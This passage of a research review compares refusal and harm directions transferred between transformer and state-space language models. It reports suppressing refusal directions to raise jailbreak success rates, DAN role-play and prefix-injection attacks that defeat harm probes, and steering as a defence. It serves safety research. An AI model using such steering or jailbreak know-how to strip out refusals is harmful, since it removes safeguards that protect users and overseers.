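| Llama to Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0 | 42.0 | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| Falcon3-Mamba to Llama | 2.5 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 2.5 |

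All six transported directions had a large effect, while random directions had almost none. The researchers fitted the maps on 250 harmful and harmless prompts, far fewer than the 4,096 source coordinates. These results are therefore fully vulnerable to the class-average problem, which comparison with random directions can't detect.

Directions transferred from Llama and Mistral had identical effects in Falcon-Mamba. We would expect this if the direction came from the map rather than the source model, but also if both transfers had succeeded. In transfers to Llama, the direction from Falcon-Mamba had a much stronger effect than the one from Falcon3-Mamba, so the maps didn't simply return one fixed vector.

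### Why a transported direction can beat the native one

In all three transfers into transformers, the transported direction suppressed refusal more than the native one did. With 200 prompts per condition, the 28.5-point gap for Falcon-Mamba to Llama is far too large to be sampling error. The 10-point gap in Mistral is borderline, and the 4-point gap in the last row could easily be chance.

Falcon-Mamba does not necessarily represent refusal better than Llama does, because a difference in means only connects two averages and may not be the most effective vector for changing behaviour. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) steers with several directions, on the view that one direction captures only part of a behaviour. A map that slightly tilts the native direction could accidentally capture more of the other directions.

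The native direction may also have been a weak benchmark in the transformers. In those models, Bosco and Srinivasan amplified transported directions in the residual stream, and they seem to have used the same site for suppression. If they also estimated the native direction there, they took it from the site that was worse in their own results.

Some of the excess may come from garbled text. Between 77% and 100% of answers under the transported directions passed a coherence check, compared with 93% to 100% under the native ones. If the 77% is from the transfer into Llama and the judge marked every failed answer as unsafe, incoherence could account for most of the 28.5 points. Bosco and Srinivasan say the successful answers were real jailbreaks, but they don't give the attack success rate among coherent answers alone.

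### Rotation maps into three architectures

Bosco and Srinivasan base their main claim on rotations. They fitted each rotation on standardised activations and suppressed the transported direction at the target's write site. The figures are again attack success rates in percent.

| Target and site | Source | No steering | Transported | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | Llama | 10.5 | 44.0 | 9.0 |
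| Falcon-Mamba | Mistral | 10.5 | 45.0 | 9.5 |
| RWKV-6, time mix | Llama | 3.0 | 54.7 | 32.3 |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | Llama | 8.9 | 93.3 | 22.8 |
| Zamba2, attention | Llama | 8.9 | 16.7 | 8.9 |

There are no usable rotation results for transformers as targets, so this evidence covers transfer in one direction only.

The transported directions had cosine similarities with the native direction of 0.998 in Falcon-Mamba and 1.00 in RWKV-6. Suppressing them was therefore almost the same as suppressing the native direction, which gave an attack success rate of 41.5% in Falcon-Mamba. The attack success rates show that each target has a direction that controls refusal, but not that the source contributed anything, because a rotation fitted on harmful and harmless prompts can produce similarities this high by itself.

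The source directions for RWKV-6 and Zamba2 came from Llama's residual stream, where Bosco and Srinivasan say a refusal direction can't be estimated cleanly. The converted directions worked well at RWKV-6's time mix and Zamba2's Mamba layers. This is easy to explain if the fit supplied the target model's own write-site direction.

#### How the judge changes the RWKV-6 result

In RWKV-6, a random direction raised attack success from 3.0% to 32.3%, so the transfer looks only moderately specific. The gap between the transported and random directions depends heavily on how the answers are judged. With refusal suppressed, the model often began with an apology and then either complied or repeated itself. A keyword check applied only to the opening counted these answers as refusals and gave attack success rates of 28.3% for the transported direction and 0.7% for the random one.

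Two human raters found harmful help in 17 of 28 answers (60.7%) under the transported direction, compared with 1 of 17 (5.9%) under the random one. The samples are small, but the direction is probably more specific than the ratings from the main judge, Llama Guard 3, suggest. Llama Guard 3 agreed with the human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, but all of these came from Falcon-Mamba, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on RWKV-6.

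#### Why Zamba2's two sites differ

Zamba2's Mamba layers gave the largest effect in the study, while the effect at its attention blocks wasn't clearly distinguishable from the random control. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that most of the refusal signal accumulates in the Mamba layers because there are so many of them. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the size of the activations, averaged 0.37 in a Mamba layer and 0.28 in an attention block. Multiplying these averages by the number of layers of each kind gives 24.9 for Mamba and 3.6 for attention.

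However, the experiment changed only four Mamba layers and five attention layers, so the totals don't explain the gap directly. The researchers also tuned the two unequally. At the attention blocks, they reused a strength chosen for amplifying refusal. They tried the same approach at the Mamba layers, but the text broke down and even the random direction scored 85%, so they searched for a better strength there. The Mamba result doesn't depend on the exact strength they chose. At a weaker setting where every answer was coherent, the transported direction reached 60% and the random one 5%.

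Another possibility is that the attention layers in a hybrid model depend on its other layers. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the Mamba-type layers in hybrids help determine what the attention layers retrieve. Changing the Mamba-type layers could therefore affect the attention layers too. That work concerns retrieving information from a text, and nobody has tested whether refusal follows the same pattern.

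Zamba2 isn't a fully independent test of convergence with Llama, because its chat version may have learned some of its answering habits from a relative of the source model. Glorioso and colleagues fine-tuned that version on several public datasets, including Llama-3-Magpie-Pro, a set of conversations generated by a Llama 3 model.

### A second direction as a test of the rotation

Bosco and Srinivasan claim that a single rotation aligns one model's whole representation space with another's. Their data can be used to test this claim beyond refusal. In each model, they compared the refusal direction with a persona direction, the average change in activations when a harmful request is wrapped in a role-play jailbreak. The cosine between the two directions was 0.65 in Llama's residual stream, −0.30 in Falcon-Mamba and −0.49 in RWKV-6.

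A rotation preserves angles, but the refusal and persona directions are 49 degrees apart in Llama and 119 degrees apart in RWKV-6. A rotation that maps Llama's refusal direction exactly onto RWKV-6's therefore leaves the two models' persona directions at least 70 degrees apart, which limits their cosine similarity to 0.34. For Falcon-Mamba, the minimum angle is 58 degrees and the limit is 0.53.

The test has two weaknesses. Standardising the coordinates can change angles, so the full conversion might do better than these limits, although it would then no longer be rigid. The result also depends on the site. The cosine at Llama's attention output was only 0.08, which would reduce the minimum miss in RWKV-6 to about 34 degrees, but the rotation into RWKV-6 started from the residual stream, where the mismatch is large. At best, the rotation aligns refusal but leaves a closely related safety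 direction badly misaligned.

Even a real match between directions wouldn't mean that the architectures refuse by the same mechanism. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced how refusal steering works inside transformers. Attention has one component that chooses which tokens to read and another that determines what to copy from them, and steering acted mainly through the second. Fixing the choice of tokens in advance reduced steering performance by only 8.83% across three model families. Refusal steering therefore depends little on the selective lookup that distinguishes attention, so it is less surprising that similar steering works without it. But in a transformer, the effect still passes largely through a component that Falcon-Mamba doesn't have.

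### Transported probes and mismatched prompts

Bosco and Srinivasan also used the rotations to transfer probes for harm. Llama's probe scored an AUROC of 1.00 in Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2. In Falcon-Mamba, it still scored 1.00 on prompts matched for sentence structure and wording, where a probe that used only surface features scored 0.54.

Scores were slightly lower on the eight held-out categories, where Falcon-Mamba's own probe and the transported probe both averaged 0.95. On discrimination, the hardest category, they scored 0.78 and 0.75 respectively. Their scores had a correlation of 0.99 across categories. Without discrimination, the correlation was still 0.85 for Llama's probe and 0.99 for Mistral's.

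RWKV-6's own probe flagged 100% of harmful requests, but it flagged none when they were combined with DAN, a widely used role-play jailbreak prompt. A probe transported from Llama also flagged none. Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the jailbreak changes the model's representation and doesn't just exploit a quirk of one probe. That may be right, but as with the held-out categories, two probes along the same axis would fail together either way.

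When the rotation was fitted on mismatched pairs of prompts, the transported probe's AUROC in Falcon-Mamba fell to 0.33. The appendix doesn't state whether the prompts were shuffled within each class or across the whole set, but the result makes it fairly clear that they were shuffled across the whole set, because shuffling within each class would have preserved the difference between classes that the probe detects.

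Let m be the share of harmful source prompts whose new partner is also harmful. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the part of the cross-covariance that links the two refusal directions becomes

¼(2m − 1) r_T r_Sᵀ

Shuffling within classes keeps m at 1, so this term keeps its full strength. It also destroys most of the competing correlations within each class, so the transported probe should still do very well. Shuffling across the whole set brings m close to 0.5, and the term nearly vanishes. If m falls below 0.5, the term turns negative and the rotation tends to reverse the probe, which would produce an AUROC below 0.5.

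The score of 0.33 therefore suggests a shuffle across classes. The same control gave 0.43 in RWKV-6 and 0.52 in Zamba2, which is also consistent with a shuffle across classes. A collapse under such a shuffle doesn't establish a shared representation. A shuffle within classes or a map fitted on neutral text would be a stronger control, but the study as described includes neither.

### Detecting harm with few labels

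A more practical experiment by Bosco and Srinivasan gives the most convincing evidence that the source model contributes something. It addresses the case where a developer has a well-studied transformer, a new state-space model, and only a few prompts labelled as harmful or harmless for the new model. They compared two ways of using these labels to build a harm detector for Falcon-Mamba. One computes a difference in means directly from the labelled prompts. The other uses the same prompts to fit a ridge map from Llama, then uses the map to transfer a direction learned in Llama from many more labels.

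Both detectors were tested on a category of harm missing from the target's labels, and the test was repeated for eight categories with 15 random draws each.

| Labelled target prompts | Transported, AUROC | Trained directly, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

The 95% interval for the difference, calculated with the eight categories as the independent observations, excluded zero in every row. With 64 labels and a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts, the transported detector caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the other caught 62.8%. When the threshold flagged 1% of harmless prompts, they caught 65.7% and 57.9%. The advantage disappeared when the test prompts came from categories that the labels covered, because both detectors were then nearly perfect.

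The formula for a ridge map shows what the source adds. With the centred activations of the k labelled prompts as the columns of X and Y, the transported direction is

Mr_S = Ya, where a = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹r_S

This is a weighted sum of the target's k activations. The direct method also takes a weighted sum of them, giving every harmful prompt the same positive weight and every harmless prompt the same negative weight. Llama therefore contributes only k numbers, which determine how much each prompt counts.

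A source made of random numbers would fail this test because its direction, computed from a large separate set of labels, would be unrelated to its activations on the k prompts. The weights would be arbitrary, and the detector would be close to guessing. If r_S were computed from only the k prompts, an exact fit would give the same direction as the direct method. The extra accuracy must therefore come from Llama's additional labels or from a helpful side effect of the ridge penalty. Repeating the transfer with r_S computed from only the k prompts would distinguish between these explanations.

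The practical benefit is less certain. Anyone who can fit this map can also run Llama, so they could use Llama's probe to label thousands more prompts and train a detector for Falcon-Mamba on those. Bosco and Srinivasan didn't test this alternative. Their result also covers only one pair of models, and better detection doesn't necessarily mean the vector will work better for steering.

### Steering as a defence

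Bosco and Srinivasan also used refusal directions to block jailbreaks. A probe checks each prompt once, and if it detects harm, the system adds the refusal direction throughout the answer. Against prefix injection, this lowered the attack success rate from 98% to 5% in Falcon-Mamba and from 47.5% to 27.5% in RWKV-6. In Zamba2, the rate fell from 31.7% to 0% with steering at the attention blocks and to 5% with steering at the Mamba layers.

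These results come from native directions, so they show that the method works in several architectures but don't test transfer. In a separate test with directions transported into Falcon-Mamba, attack success fell from 97% to 28.5% with Llama's direction and 29.5% with Mistral's. It was 5% with the native direction, but the tests used different sets of layers, which may explain part of the gap.

As a defence, steering offered no advantage over a much simpler system that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same probe detects harm. Both reduced attack success in Falcon-Mamba to 0%, as measured by a keyword check. On a difficult set of harmless prompts, the steered model refused 46.3% and the fixed refusal system 47.5%, compared with 32.5% for the undefended model. Both systems act only when the probe detects harm, so any attack that evades the probe defeats both.

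The two systems tied only for short answers of 64 tokens. At 256 tokens, attack success under steering rose from 5% to 17.5% for prefix injection and from 30% to 55% for role-play. Only 10.5% and 23.5% of those answers, respectively, were coherent, and no steering strength tested both blocked the attacks and kept the text readable. A fixed refusal has neither problem, so it is the better choice for answers of realistic length.

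Role-play attacks also required a different defense in each model. In Falcon-Mamba, adding the refusal direction while suppressing the persona direction cut the attacks' success rate from 81.5% to 17.5%. The same combination raised the success rate from 19% to 57% in RWKV-6, when the researchers applied it to every prompt, and from 0% to 8.3% in Zamba2. Amplifying refusal alone lowered the rate to 8% in RWKV-6, so the increase there came from suppressing the persona direction.

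## Whether models share the recognition of harm or the decision to refuse

Even when the anchors and controls are sound, a transported direction that makes another model refuse could support any of three claims:

- both models represent how harmful a request is along corresponding directions;
- both represent the choice to decline along corresponding directions;
- both use the same circuit, meaning the same chain of components, to get from harm to refusal.

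The standard refusal direction can't separate the recognition of harm from the decision to refuse. It comes from comparing harmful prompts, most of which the model refuses, with harmless prompts, most of which it answers, so harm and refusal change together.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside one model

A chat model receives each request inside a template of fixed marker tokens, some of which come between the request and the answer. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker before the answer, using the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

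The informative cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it wrongly refused. The harmful requests it answered resembled other harmful requests at the end of the request, but resembled answered harmless requests at the last marker. The wrongly refused harmless requests showed the opposite pattern.

The harmfulness direction is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, and the refusal direction is the difference in mean activations between refused and accepted requests at the last marker. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1. The harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal direction up to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction.

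To show that the harmfulness and refusal directions do different things, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests moved Qwen2's answers from "No" towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No".

This is good evidence that the vectors differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged. "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a typical way to begin a refusal, so steering towards refusal could hide a change in the model's judgement. Neutral answer options, such as A and B, would avoid this problem.

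*HARC* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between the harm-recognition and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B varies by layer, and that the two diverge most in the late layers. It reports a similar structure in five model families. Transferring a direction at a middle layer may therefore carry over more of both than transferring one near the output.

A model can also recognise harm in the same way across languages but refuse more often in some than in others. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) computed a separate harm direction for each language in a multilingual model. At one middle layer, the directions for Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.95 with one another and 0.90 with the English direction. Yet the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction at every layer. Two separate models could likewise recognise harm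 in the same way but differ in when they refuse.

### What a single transported vector may carry

Let h and d be orthogonal unit vectors representing harm and the decision to refuse. Suppose the target model's native refusal direction is an equal mixture, h + d. If a map preserves the harm part but only a fifth of the decision part, the transported direction is h + 0.2d. Its cosine with the native direction is 0.83, but its cosine with d is only 0.20. A map that preserved the decision part but only a fifth of the harm part would also score 0.83, so we can't tell from a high cosine which part transferred. We may not be able to tell from behaviour either, because adding either part to a model like Llama 3 produces refusals.

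The token at which activations are taken can change how much a vector reflects the recognition of harm and how much it reflects the decision to refuse. Cristofano rebuilt refusal directions from 20 concepts, taking every activation at the final token of the user's prompt. If this means the last token before the markers that close the user's turn, the vectors came from the position where Zhao and colleagues found mainly harmfulness. Their success in suppressing refusal would then suggest that the target models need to recognise harm in order to refuse, but it would not show whether the models represent the decision to refuse in the same way.

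Researchers can test separately whether models share the recognition of harm and whether they share the decision to refuse. To test the first, they could fit a map between two models on neutral text, use it to transfer a harm probe to the target model, and score the probe on harmful requests the target answers and harmless requests it refuses. The probe will rank the harmful requests higher if it detects harm and lower if it detects refusal. The usual test set can't distinguish these cases because its harmful requests are also the ones the target refuses, so either kind of probe scores high.

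Bosco and Srinivasan ask whether a state-space model has "the *same* refusal representation" as a transformer, and part of their evidence is a transported harm probe. Even with a suitable map, the probe would support only shared recognition of harm, not a shared decision to refuse. In their own Falcon-Mamba results, the direction their detector uses detects harm well, but amplifying it does not control refusal, so they steer with the difference in means instead.

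Testing whether models share the decision to refuse requires a source direction computed by contrasting refused and answered requests of similar harmfulness. *PRISM* came close to this by contrasting harmful requests that led to unsafe tool calls with harmful requests that didn't. If the transported direction represents only the decision, adding it should raise the target model's refusal rate without changing its answers to neutrally worded questions about harm.

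Testing a transferred direction on different categories of harm would also help show whether it represents recognition of harm or the decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between risk categories, while refusal directions are more alike. A direction that works in the target model for every category, including those absent from the source prompts, is therefore more likely to represent the decision to refuse than one that works for only some.

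### Refusal along several directions

Even the decision to refuse may not correspond to a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used an optimisation procedure to search for directions that control refusal, instead of calculating a difference in means. They looked for sets of perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N such that every mixture

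λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero and at least one above it,

controls refusal. Such a set of mixtures is called a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, although the effect became less reliable as dimensions were added, especially in smaller models.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other, because ablating one at an early layer changes what later layers compute. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the cosine similarity between the activations and the other unchanged at every layer. They trained several directions to meet this standard approximately, and all of them affected refusal, though those trained later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of them together suppressed refusal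 more, which suggests that they contribute separately. However, the team optimised every direction towards the same sample answers, so their method may have missed other mechanisms.

Two perpendicular directions can both control refusal, so a transported direction may work even if its cosine similarity with the target model's own refusal direction is zero. Its success would show that it lies in the target's refusal cone, but its position there might not correspond to the source direction.

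An accidental hit is unlikely if the transported direction could point anywhere. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector has on average only 5/4,096 of its squared length, or 0.12%, in a given five-dimensional subspace. But activations at the last markers vary along far fewer axes. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured this with the participation ratio. With eᵢ for the variance along principal component i, it is

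(Σeᵢ)² / Σeᵢ²

and it gives the effective number of axes. At the marker where the answer is about to begin, it was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models from different developers.

If the refusal cone lay within 15 such axes, a random vector confined to them would have, on average, a third of its squared length in the cone's five dimensions. Nobody has shown that the cone lies there, and many of these vectors would point the wrong way along some of the cone's axes. Still, the calculation shows why random vectors drawn from the whole space are too weak a control.

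Cosines at this position also have to be larger to be distinguishable from chance. In 15 dimensions, about 5% of random pairs have a cosine beyond ±0.5, while in 5,120 dimensions the same share falls beyond about ±0.03. Reblitz-Richardson's control comparisons gave similar thresholds, from 0.41 to 0.51. A transported direction with a cosine of 0.4 to the native one might therefore be no closer than chance.

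Different kinds of refusal also have different directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares eleven directions, computed from four broad groups of prompts: unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, requests with missing information, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Cosine similarities between the directions in Gemma-2-9B were typically 0.4 to 0.6, but adding any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Their effects differed mainly in the style of the refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details.

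Ablation was more selective. Ablating a safety direction almost eliminated safety refusals, but the models still refused roughly 30–50% of the prompts that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. If researchers only add a transported direction and count refusals, they therefore can't tell which kind of refusal they have transferred. They could distinguish the kinds better by recording the style of the refusals, or by ablating the direction and scoring each kind separately.

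### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Sadeghi and Becker provide the best comparison of how well probes and steering directions transfer between families. They tested both uses in all six ordered pairs of their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with maps fitted on neutral text. They first showed that the best direction for detecting a concept differs from the best one for steering, even inside one model. They compared directions of the form

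w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance of activations within each class. With a small λ, the formula gives less weight to axes along which examples of the same class vary widely. With a very large λ, it returns Δμ.

The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for Δμ. The best steering directions were closer to Δμ than the best probes were. The direction that gave roughly the best truthfulness probe shifted the models towards true answers only 21–64% as much as Δμ did when both had the same effect on neutral text.

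The table shows how well each kind of direction worked after transfer, compared with the target model's own direction. "Unknown" is the contrast between questions a model can't answer correctly and those it can. Its steering score is the increase in "I don't know" replies to questions the model would otherwise have answered wrongly and inconsistently.

| Concept | Probe: share of above-chance AUROC | Steering: share of native effect |
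|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 81–91% | 44–69% |
| Sentiment | 86–91% | 65–93% |
| "Unknown" | 89–96% | 30–79% |

For truthfulness and sentiment, the steering direction kept a smaller share than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. Part of this gap comes from the way AUROC behaves near its maximum. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with equal spread,

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where d′ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 has a d′ of 2.66. Losing a third of that separation lowers its AUROC only to 0.895, so it still keeps 84% of its advantage over guessing. Measured by d′, the transferred probes kept 65–79%, and they did better than steering in nine cases instead of 11.

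Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance. The cases come from only three models, so they aren't independent. Some of the loss in steering may also be due to inaccurate maps. The evidence weakly favours better transfer for probes.

This is not evidence that models share the recognition of harm more than the decision to refuse, because probing and steering are two uses of a direction, and researchers can probe or steer either concept. A full comparison would need all four combinations, tested through the same neutral map and in the same pairs of models, and nobody has published one.

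"Unknown" is the closest of the three concepts to refusal, because steering towards it makes a model decline to answer. Models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56–0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If refusal behaves similarly, a transported direction should often work but lose a substantial and unpredictable part of its effect. Armstrong and colleagues found an average recovery of 54% for refusal with maps fitted on ordinary questions, which fits this prediction.

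There are two reasons for caution. Admitting ignorance is different from refusing a harmful request, and ablating a safety direction leaves many refusals based on ignorance in place. Sadeghi and Becker also used plain text without chat templates, so their maps did not cover the closing markers where Zhao and colleagues found the clearest signal of refusal.

### Similar decisions through different circuits

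Steering can't show that two models use the same circuit, because adding a refusal direction bypasses whatever normally produces that direction. Researchers can study the circuit with interchange tests, in which they run a model on one of two matched requests, replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from the other request, and measure how far its behaviour shifts towards its behaviour on that other request.

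Reblitz-Richardson did this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of requests. The experiment first replaced a single harm direction, then expanded the replaced part to a three-dimensional subspace computed from moral stories, fables and ethical judgements. Expanding it had a stronger effect on the model's moral judgements, but the model's refusals stayed at the level reached with the harm direction alone. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral subspace. Refusal in this model seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and to be unaffected by much of what the model represents about right and wrong.

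Models other than OLMo gave different results. Refusal in Llama-3.1-8B responded to broad moral content, while the result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear. GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, responded to harm, but its reasoning could then change whether it refused. A vector taken at the end of the prompt can miss the effect of that reasoning. The differences between model families are provisional, because Reblitz-Richardson presents these comparisons as a consistency check and OLMo as the only full causal test.

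If the differences are confirmed, OLMo and Llama could have corresponding refusal directions that respond to different information. A direction transferred between them would work in both, but a jailbreak that changed the moral framing of a request might affect only Llama. To test for a shared circuit, researchers would have to run the same interchange intervention in both models, use a map to match the replaced parts, and check whether refusal responds to the same information at comparable stages.

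### A shared safety representation or shared general features

Transfer may succeed because safety training leads separate models to similar representations of harm and refusal. A more modest explanation is that models share general features learned from ordinary text, such as crime, danger, instructions and apologies, and a map can rebuild a refusal direction from these features. Cristofano's method is based on the second explanation and treats concept directions as a "shared vocabulary".

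The best argument for a shared safety representation is that the transfer is specific. Features common to both models can be combined in countless ways, yet the source's refusal direction maps to a combination that makes the target refuse. When Armstrong and colleagues sent random source directions through maps fitted on ordinary questions, they recovered almost none of the effect. Harmfulness and refusal are also separable in several model families, and refusal cones appear in every model that Wollschläger and colleagues tested.

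But a general correspondence between the two models' activations would produce the same specificity. If the target's activations are approximately an affine function of the source's on all text, that function also converts the source's refusal direction into the target's. The two directions then correspond because the models represent the same prompts in corresponding ways, whether or not safety training contributed to that correspondence. The transported direction makes the target refuse because the target has learned to refuse when its activations shift along its own version of the source's direction.

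The best argument for general features is that a direction transported with neutral anchors still produces refusal. A ridge map's output is a weighted sum of the target's activations on the anchors, so this direction is built entirely from activations on neutral text.

Much of the refusal direction doesn't come from pre-training, which is a difficulty for this view. In OLMo-3, the moral subspace had a cosine of 0.757 between the base and post-trained models, while the refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155. The refusal direction also lay among the 10% of axes with the least variance. Ridge regression shrinks such axes the most, so a neutral map should lose much of the decision to refuse and keep more of the recognition of harm. Armstrong and colleagues' maps, fitted on ordinary questions, had a coverage of 0.88 for the source refusal directions. This would make sense if those directions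 consisted largely of harm recognition, which the target's own circuit then turned into refusal.

Researchers could test the two explanations using a source model that has had no safety training. They would compute its harmful-minus-harmless direction and transport it into an unrelated chat model through a neutral map. If this direction caused as many refusals as one from the source's chat version, general features would be enough to explain the transfer. If only the chat version's direction worked, safety training must have added something that the two chat models share.

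The existing evidence is mixed and comes from models that share a base model. Du and colleagues added a direction from the base model to two of its descendants. It had little effect in Meta's chat model but made the Tulu 3 model refuse most harmless prompts.
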